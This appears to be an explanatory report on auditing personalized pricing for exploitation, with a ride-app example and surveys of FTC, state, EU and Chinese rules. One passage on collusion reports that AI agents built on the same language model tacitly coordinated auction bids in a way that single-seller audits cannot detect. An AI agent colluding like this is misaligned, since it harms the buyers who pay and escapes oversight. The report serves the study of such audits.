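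Huang and Hooker also want auditors to fix the sample, the test and the tolerance before they see any results, and to choose among verdicts of pass, fail and insufficient information. Suppose the tolerance lets a company charge stranded riders up to $1 more than others. If the confidence interval for the gap runs from −$0.30 to $0.60, the system passes. If it runs from $2 to $4, the system fails. If it runs from −$1 to $5, the information is insufficient and the auditor needs more data. This prevents a company with very little data from claiming to be fair just because nobody found a significant gap.

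### Wealth, urgency or a mistake?

The company's random price tests are the best source on price sensitivity, but they don't show the reasons behind it. Kallus and Zhou (2020) point out in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* that a seller usually learns only whether somebody bought at one price.

Three groups of passengers might all book 85% of the time at $40 and 80% of the time at $60: executives, nurses with no other way home, and tourists who don't know that a night bus leaves from the next terminal. The price test can't distinguish between them. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei list several reasons why a group might accept higher prices in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, including the effort of searching, not knowing what rivals charge, and poor financial literacy.

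Other data can separate the three groups:

- **Income records** would identify the executives, although a rich person can also be stranded. The auditor can compare the same person's bookings on different nights. An executive accepts $60 on an ordinary evening, while a nurse probably accepts it only when the trains have stopped.
- **Surveys** can ask what else a passenger could have done, ideally within a day or two.
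- **Comparison with informed buyers** helps to find mistakes. Airport staff know every way into town. If staff with similar incomes, making the same journey at the same hour, book only 30% of the time at $60, the tourists are probably paying for what they don't know.
- **An information test** is stronger still. The app could tell a random half of passengers about the bus. If the tourists' bookings fall from 80% to 30% and the executives' stay the same, the tourists' low price sensitivity was mostly a mistake.

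The nurses remain hard to classify because they fully understand their situation. The auditor can show that they pay more because they have no alternative, but further measurement will not show whether charging them more is wrong.

Companies will rarely volunteer to run the information test because it costs them sales. An auditor may be able to use chance events instead, such as a week when the airport put up signs for the bus.

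### What happened to buyers afterwards

Evidence from after the sale is most useful for detecting buyers' mistakes. A month later, the auditor can ask a random sample of buyers whether they would buy the same thing again at the same price, and compare the answers of those who paid high and low personalized prices. Refund requests, cancelled add-ons and unused subscriptions provide similar evidence without a survey. Complaints are less reliable, because people who are confused or exhausted may never complain. The auditor will learn little about the nurses from these methods, because they would make the same choice again.

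Missed payments matter most in lending, but they are also easy to misread there. Suppose a lender randomly offers 1,000 people a loan at 20% interest and another 1,000 a loan at 30%. At the lower rate, 600 people borrow and 60 of them (10%) miss a payment. At the higher rate, 400 borrow and 60 (15%) miss a payment. The share may be larger at the higher rate only because that rate deterred 200 people who would have repaid, not because it pushed borrowers into trouble. Among everyone who received an offer, 6% missed a payment in both groups. Kallus and Zhou describe the evidence on whether higher rates cause defaults as mixed.

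An auditor can also compare the lender's profits across groups of borrowers. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. Loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which suggests that their prices were relatively favourable. The researchers traced the gaps to miscalibration, meaning that the predicted risks did not match how borrowers actually repaid.

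An auditor can use profits to check the cost part of a price, since a company that exaggerates the risk of vulnerable customers will earn unusually high profits from them. But low profit doesn't prove fair treatment. When a borrower pays three late fees and then defaults, both the borrower and the lender may end up worse off.

### Limits on price gaps

An auditor who finds a gap may recommend a limit on it, and will first have to choose what to measure. Kallus and Zhou offer measures that use only prices and purchases. If *P* is the price a person sees and *D* is 1 if the person buys and 0 otherwise, two of the measures for groups *a* and *b* are

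price gap = E[*P* | *a*] − E[*P* | *b*]

access gap = E[*D* | *a*] − E[*D* | *b*].

Comparisons of price and access can lead to opposite conclusions. In the airport example with the battery reading removed, stranded passengers see fares $10.42 higher on average, but 83% of them ride, compared with 46% of the others. An auditor who looked only at access would conclude that the system favours stranded people.

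Access is a better measure for things people need but might go without. Kallus and Zhou used a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly chosen price. They estimated that personalized prices would raise the share of low-income people who take the vaccine from 24.2% to 27.5% and increase revenue by nearly 2%. Low-income people would pay less on average, so a rule requiring equal average prices would prevent some of this gain.

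Cohen and colleagues studied what a profit-seeking company does when a rule limits the gap between two groups. In one of their examples, scaled up to dollars, a product costs $6 to supply. Customers in the first group, who make up 35% of the total, value it at between $0 and $10, and those in the second at between $0 and $45. Without a rule, the company charges the first group $8 and the second $25.50.

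If a rule makes the company close about a fifth of that gap, it charges roughly $9.10 and $22.90. The second group gains and total surplus rises, but the share of the first group who buy falls from 20% to 9%. If the rule is any stricter, the company earns more by charging everyone $25.50. At that price, the first group buys nothing and the second group loses its price cut.

Whether the limit helps vulnerable customers therefore depends on which group they are in. If the low-price customers are poor, even a mild limit hurts them, and a strict one shuts them out. If the high-price customers are vulnerable, as stranded passengers are, a mild limit helps them, but a strict one may not. Before recommending a limit, the auditor should use the company's price tests to estimate how strict it could be before the company would abandon its low-price customers.

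Besides equal prices, Cohen and colleagues considered equal shares of buyers, equal average surplus, and equal average valuations among the people who don't buy. If the two groups value the product differently on average, no pair of prices can satisfy all four. A company can usually find one measure on which it looks fair, which is another reason to choose the measure before seeing the data.

A limit can also work badly if the company isn't allowed to know who belongs to which group. Kallus and Zhou show that meeting a limit on average prices costs a company more revenue when it isn't allowed to base prices on group membership. In a simple version of their model, some customers in both groups would get lower prices if the company could use group membership to set them.

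### Auditing from price logs

Economists who study collusion have worked out in detail how to audit a pricing algorithm from its records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tests whether a seller could have earned more by changing its prices while its rivals kept theirs the same. A seller in a cartel should find many more such opportunities than a competitive seller, which should find few, because the cartel member could undercut the others.

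The auditor needs a log of each price posted, the resulting sales and the probability with which the algorithm chose that price. The probabilities make it possible to estimate sales at prices the seller used only occasionally. If an app showed $50 to a random 10% of riders and 40 of them booked, about 400 would have booked had everyone seen $50. The average gain from replacing price *p* with price *q* over *T* rounds is then

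*R*(*p*, *q*) = (1/*T*) × Σ π(*p*) × [(*q* − *c*) *x*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*) *x*(*p*)],

where π(*p*) is the probability of posting *p* in a round, *x* is sales in that round and *c* is the seller's cost. The auditor finds the best replacement for each price and adds up the gains. The total is called the seller's calibrated regret, and a high figure fails the audit.

The test's weak point is the seller's cost, *c*. The auditor usually knows only a range of plausible costs, and a seller passes if any cost in that range makes its regret low. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers whose learning algorithms settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. At a cost of 0.3, it fell to about 0.003. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but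 pass if the auditor's range included 0.3.

That seller had given its algorithm the right cost. A dishonest seller could enter a false cost or report one to the auditor. The researchers suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and mention that pricing software could be required to log the costs its users enter.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that bidders in an auction can pay less by making their bids rise and fall together, even if each bidder's own record looks exactly like that of a bidder who is competing. A test that uses only one bidder's prices can't detect this however much data it has, and they argue that the regret test would probably miss it too. Two AI agents built on the same language model showed this pattern slightly without communicating, while agents built on different models showed almost none of it. Auditing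 ride apps one at a time could miss the effect of a shared supplier in the same way.

The regret test can't detect exploitation. A company that charges stranded passengers $60 because that is the most profitable fare has no reason to regret it, so it passes. An exploitation audit can use the same log and recorded probabilities, but it must calculate what customers lose. Like the regret test, it can be misled by false cost figures. If a company claims that carrying a stranded passenger costs $35 when it really costs $20, its $40 markup looks like $25.

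### Collecting data on vulnerability

Companies often don't know which of their customers are confused or in debt, and customers may have good reasons to keep this private. Lenders and insurers have the same problem with race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that US lenders generally may not collect information on race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors infer it from other data, and errors in those inferences distort their results.

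In the airport example, suppose the auditor of the retrained system has no survey and treats everyone with a low battery as stranded. A quarter of the stranded passengers had charged phones, and a quarter of the others had low batteries. The auditor measures a gap of $4.90, less than half the true gap of $10.42.

Deliberate errors are easier to correct for than accidental ones because the auditor knows the error rate. The auditor could ask passengers whether they had another way home and have each of them secretly draw one of four cards, answering truthfully if they draw any of the first three and giving the opposite answer if they draw the fourth. Nobody can tell from an answer whether that person was stranded. The raw gap is again $4.90, but the auditor can use the known error rate to work back to $10.42. This method needs a sample roughly four times as large. *Discrimination-free Insurance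 Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) develops a related idea for insurers, setting fair premiums from sensitive data that has been altered to protect privacy.

Auditors can't rely on asking people about some facts, such as whether they have dementia, because the people concerned may not be able to answer or consent. An independent body could instead match a company's price log to health or benefit records and report only averages. Whichever method the auditor uses, the pricing team should never see results for individuals, because those results would give the company a list of people who can't refuse a high price.

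### Trade secrets

Most of the audit doesn't require anyone to read a company's pricing model. Counterfactual tests need only the ability to submit inputs and see prices, while splitting prices and following up buyers require logs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point about collusion, where regulators can test a seller's data "without inspecting proprietary source code". This helps address companies' valid concern that an audit could expose their models to rivals, or to customers who would learn how to trigger discounts.

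Retraining is the exception because it uses the company's data and training process. The company can retrain the model on its own computers while the auditor chooses which inputs to remove and checks the results. The auditor can also sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only the size of the gaps.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that detecting collusion is likely to be easier for an authority with the code, training data and full price history than for one with only part of the price history. Regulators have to weigh detection against confidentiality when deciding how much access to give. For exploitation, a sensible minimum is the offer log plus the ability to rerun decisions. With the log alone, an auditor can find gaps between customers' offers but can't establish which facts about the customer cause them.

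### What companies are advised to do

The Future of Privacy Forum's guide, which Spivack developed in consultation with companies, makes seven recommendations. Companies should map the data behind their prices, test data and algorithms for bias, decide which uses of data are off limits, tell customers how data affects prices, and offer discounts only from genuine baseline prices. They should take more care with essentials such as food and housing, for example by capping increases after a disaster or having a person review unusually large ones. They should also make sure their software suppliers follow the same policies.

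Several of these would make an audit easier. A data map shows which inputs to test, and a genuine baseline price gives the auditor something to compare discounts with. The guide also warns that leaving out protected traits does not guarantee fair results.

But it frames bias testing around protected characteristics such as race or sex, and doesn't call for companies to test whether people pay more when they are in a hurry, confused or in debt. It also doesn't call for an independent auditor, or for checks on refunds, missed payments or regret after a sale. It calls for suppliers to explain what data they use "without violating trade secret" protections, but doesn't cover how a company should check a supplier that refuses.

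The airport app could pass the recommended bias test while charging most stranded passengers $60. The test would show no gap by race or sex if people of every race and sex were equally likely to miss the last train. Sending unusually high fares to a human reviewer would help only if the company set the threshold below $60 and the reviewer knew that the trains had stopped.

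## What do the laws forbid, and what must an auditor prove?

Most rules on personalized pricing depend on whether a seller used personal data to set a price, or whether it told the customer it did, and few depend on whether it took advantage of someone's weakness. An auditor who shows that an app charges stranded passengers $60 may therefore not have found anything illegal.

### The FTC's proposed policy

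The United States has no federal law written for personalized pricing. In the enforcement policy it proposed on 19 August 2026, the FTC concedes that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit the practice in all circumstances. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Where customers reasonably expect everyone to get the same price, a seller should clearly disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for it, and the types of data used. Telling a customer only that her price is "specially selected" would probably mislead her, but telling her that it reflects an estimate of her willingness to pay, based on past purchases from the same account, would probably be enough.

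The policy would not create a new offence, so the FTC would still have to prove a violation of existing law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. For a deception case, an auditor would have to establish the first two of the four claims, that prices differ and that they differ because of who the buyer is. The FTC would add that customers expected a uniform price. Nobody would have to show that any customer was vulnerable.

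Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC accepts that a higher price may be such an injury, so the auditor would also need a benchmark price. This resembles the fourth claim, except that the injured consumers don't have to be vulnerable.

Yet several of the FTC's examples of suspect pricing involve signs that a consumer is vulnerable. A hotel charges more to a guest who seems to be travelling to a funeral, a ride company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because its data suggests a life-threatening emergency, and a food delivery company quotes higher prices to people who seem unable to leave home. The FTC lists these as examples of pricing "without adequate disclosure". In a footnote, it declines for now to say whether fully disclosed pricing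 can be unfair, so the proposal doesn't settle whether the hotel could legally charge the mourner more if it told her why.

The FTC reasons that informed customers can protect themselves by browsing privately, choosing another retailer or not buying, but a person having a heart attack can do none of these. The agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness offers a better argument for this case. It treats undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients, as a harm they cannot reasonably avoid. Evidence that a markup fell on people who couldn't refuse would support a similar argument about prices, but the FTC has not committed to making it.

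The comment period on the FTC's draft policy closed in September, and *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) found no final version as of 14 November. The Future of Privacy Forum's comments asked whether undisclosed personalization is deceptive when it lowers a price, and how the FTC would decide that a price is "higher". The Forum recommended comparing the price with the retailer's real internal baseline.

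### New York's compulsory notice

Since 2025, New York State law has required sellers that set prices by algorithm using a customer's personal data to show a fixed sentence with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The law's definition of personal data, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), covers anything that could reasonably be linked to a consumer or a device. The act exempts insurers, certain financial institutions and discounts under existing subscriptions. Ride companies may also use location data to calculate a fare from distance and time without giving notice.

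To prove a violation of this law, an auditor would have to show that an algorithm used the customer's data to set the price and that the notice was missing. A log of the model's inputs could be enough to show that the data was used. The auditor wouldn't have to show that the customer paid more than anyone else, because the law requires the same wording for a surcharge on a mourner and a discount for a lapsed customer. This also means the customer can't tell from the notice whether her price was raised or lowered.

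The National Retail Federation argued that the law violated its members' First Amendment right to free speech because the sentence would make shoppers think the prices were exploitative. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. He found the sentence purely factual, since a seller has to display it only when it is true, and relied partly on an earlier ruling that upheld calorie counts on menus. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the retailers' appeal as pending.

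Bans are at greater risk in court than notice requirements. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law that restricted landlords from setting rents on the recommendations of certain software. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech, so the state has to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goals. She called the decision a "close call". The case concerned coordination between landlords rather than personal data, but if other courts extend the reasoning to personalized pricing, states will need evidence that the practice harms people, and audits could supply some of it.

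### Bans in American states and cities

Maryland's ban took effect on 1 October 2026. It bars food retailers and grocery delivery services from using personal data to set higher prices for covered food, unless the customer consents or another exception applies, according to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026). The law separately restricts the use of data about legally protected classes. Shoppers can't sue under the law. The state's attorney general must warn a company and give it 45 days to fix the problem, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* (2026).

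Because Maryland forbids only *higher* prices, the state must prove what the customer would otherwise have paid. Ro (2026), in *Maryland enacts a first-of-its-kind surveillance pricing law, but there are loopholes*, identifies the baseline price and the exemption for loyalty programmes as weak points. If the ban doesn't cover discounts, a grocer could raise its standard price and use personal data to choose who gets a discount.

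Connecticut's ban covers retailers of all kinds and delivery services, according to Skadden (2026), but doesn't take effect until 1 July 2027. Consumer Reports considers it better than Maryland's law but says it still has significant weaknesses.

New Jersey's grocery pricing law, which mostly takes effect in August 2027, forbids any strategy that "determines or varies" a price using personal data, according to Inside Privacy's *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). So it apparently would not be necessary to prove that someone paid more than a baseline. Customers can sue, and loyalty programmes must publicly disclose their pricing benefits and data practices.

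A bill that the New York City Council passed on 12 November 2026 goes further by covering goods and services generally. It was awaiting the mayor's signature in mid-November and would take effect a year after becoming law. It exempts insurance, pricing based on credit reports, and certain discounts. Businesses would face fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The bill would let customers ask a business what personal data it considered in setting a price and how it did so. Volunteers in a synchronized shopper test could all make this request, and the answers might show why one of them got a coupon and another did not.

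The council called the practice predatory, citing a whistleblower who alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, also quotes Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who thinks companies forced to change their pricing for New York may do so nationally. To win a case about batteries, the city would have to show that battery data changed the price a customer saw. It would not have to show that people with low batteries were desperate or overpaid on average. New York State's legislature passed a similar ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by 13 November.

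### Three approaches in the European Union

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. Sellers don't have to disclose the basis for the price or the data they used, and ordinary dynamic pricing needs no notice. The directive also excludes gambling and passenger transport, so it probably wouldn't require a ride app to notify a stranded passenger. Separate directives require similar notices for financial services sold at a distance, from June 2026, and for consumer credit, from November 2026.

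The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, comes closer to a rule against exploitation. It protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Courts then judge the practice by how it affects an average member of that group. Under European Commission guidance from 2021, vulnerability can also come from a person's circumstances at a particular time. The guidance gives the example of a trader who targets credit offers at people it knows are in financial trouble.

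The directive also bans undue influence, and one relevant factor is whether a trader exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. An airline that raises a mourner's fare after detecting her searches for funeral flowers fits this description. But the trader has to be aware of the misfortune, which is hard to prove if its system has learned only that people who open the app repeatedly will pay more. The practice must also lead the customer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. A stranded passenger would have booked at the usual fare too, so her lawyer would have to argue that accepting worse terms counts as a different decision. The directive's definition of a transactional decision supports this argument because it covers decisions about the terms of a purchase.

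Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, is the closest match to the four claims. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

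An auditor would therefore need evidence for the third and fourth claims, that prices track a vulnerability and that vulnerable people lose as a result. The loss would also have to be serious. A loan that pushes someone into default might qualify, but an extra $15 on one ride is unlikely to.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of AI that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor areas who are in dire financial trouble. Under them, over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation, but conditions that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, do not. Being stranded after the last train would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason.

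Under the guidelines, a biased system that accidentally harms disadvantaged people does not automatically count as exploiting them. But the company may be liable if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them, can foresee significant harm and fails to correct the discrimination. An internal audit could therefore affect a company's liability, because managers who have read its findings can no longer claim they did not know.

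The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may add rules on personalization and the exploitation of consumers' weaknesses. It consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then need to agree on a text, so auditors will have to rely on existing law for some time.

### China's test of reasonableness

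China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair. Article 24 forbids "unreasonable differential treatment" of individuals in prices and other terms of trade. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms apply the same standard to prices based on consumers' preferences and trading habits. A 2024 regulation on consumer rights also forbids businesses to charge different prices for the same product, under the same conditions, without the consumer's knowledge.

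An auditor in China would have to establish the first two claims and then persuade the authorities that the difference is unreasonable. Antitrust guidelines issued in 2021 for dominant platforms accept introductory offers for new users within a reasonable period and random offers under fair rules, which suggests that similar differences might be judged reasonable. Instacart's price tests might therefore be defensible if they were random, as the company says, but a lasting markup on loyal riders would be harder to justify. The auditor wouldn't have to prove that a markup fell on desperate people, but doing so would presumably be a strong argument that the treatment was unreasonable.

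### Which vulnerable customers do the rules protect?

Suppose a ride app charges a stranded passenger more because she keeps opening it, a delivery service charges a housebound disabled customer more for milk because of her order history, and an online lender adds a markup, beyond the cost of risk, for a man who has just missed a payment. None of the sellers discloses anything. The likely results under the main rules are:

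| Rule | Stranded passenger | Housebound customer | Indebted borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal | Illegal if riders expect uniform fares | Probably illegal | Unclear, since credit prices normally vary |
| New York notice | Illegal without the notice | Illegal without the notice | Exempt if the lender is a listed institution |
| Maryland ban | Outside its scope | Illegal without consent or another exception | Outside its scope |
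| New York City bill | Illegal | Illegal | Exempt if based on credit reports |
| EU price notice | Outside its scope | Illegal without a notice | Illegal without a notice |
| EU unfair practices | Illegal only if the app knew of her predicament and it impaired her judgement | Possibly illegal | Possibly illegal |
| EU AI Act | Probably legal | Illegal if it distorts her behaviour and the harm is significant | Illegal if it distorts his behaviour and the harm is significant |
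| China | Illegal if unreasonable | Illegal if unreasonable | Illegal if unreasonable |

The passenger's case shows the gap most clearly. The rules that would forbid her treatment would do so because the app used her data, and they would apply equally if it had charged her extra for being rich. The European rules on vulnerability mostly describe lasting characteristics, or misfortunes that cloud a person's judgement, but she is thinking clearly and has no other way home.

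A ban on using personal data, however, can stop exploitation without proof of vulnerability. A regulator that had to prove vulnerability from company records would lose many cases in which consumers really were vulnerable. But the ban also stops some prices that help poor people, and it doesn't protect a passenger whose app charges everybody $60 once the trains have stopped.

### Disclosure or a ban?

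Business groups say New Jersey's law could jeopardize loyalty programmes and discounts, according to the New Jersey Globe's *Sherrill signs law banning 'surveillance pricing' on groceries* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum likewise argues that many retailers personalize prices in order to lower them. Most ZipRecruiter prospects would have paid less under personalized pricing, which lends this some support. EPIC, a privacy group that supports bans, counters in *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026) that the practice makes shoppers' discounts worse. Both could be right about different products, depending on whether sellers raise their list prices.

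Lawmakers have tried to settle the argument by exempting loyalty programmes. New York City's bill lets opt-in programmes set tiers by past purchases, as long as the business doesn't combine these with other personal data. But a programme could still use past purchases to offer its smallest discounts to the customers who depend on it most, and a prosecutor would then have to argue that this was not a genuine reward.

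Requiring disclosure preserves the discounts but leaves customers to protect themselves. Gedye argues in IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools* that consumers should not be responsible for reading detailed disclosures. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) calls for limits on harmful uses of data as well. Sellers object that a full explanation takes more space than a product page or phone screen has. A short notice like New York's fits but gives customers too little information to act on.

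Evidence about how buyers respond is limited. In an OECD laboratory experiment with consumers in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021, notices about personalized pricing did little to help participants recognize it and had no significant effect on what they bought. The FTC cites a 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, who found that people consider prices less fair when a seller bases them on individual data than when it sets them for broader groups. That study measured opinions, and people may still pay a price they consider unfair.

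The FTC also cites a 2024 paper by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market personalize prices than when all or none do. Any ban that exempts some of a market's sellers carries this risk.

The airport example shows how strongly customers would have to react for a notice to help. Charging $60 to passengers who opened the app repeatedly and $40 to everyone else earned the ride company $780 more per 1,000 passengers than a single $50 fare. Of the 270 people who booked at $60, 240 were stranded and 30 had another way home. If the company has to tell passengers when it has raised their fare, the stranded passengers still book. Each $60 ride makes a $40 profit, so personalized fares become less profitable than a single fare only if at least 20 of the other 30 passengers decide not to book. In that case, the company returns to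 $50 for everyone and the stranded passengers save $10 each. If the 30 react as little as the OECD's participants did, the fare stays at $60. A ban on using the number of app openings would lower the stranded passengers' fare to $50 without relying on a notice, but it would also raise the $40 fare to $50.
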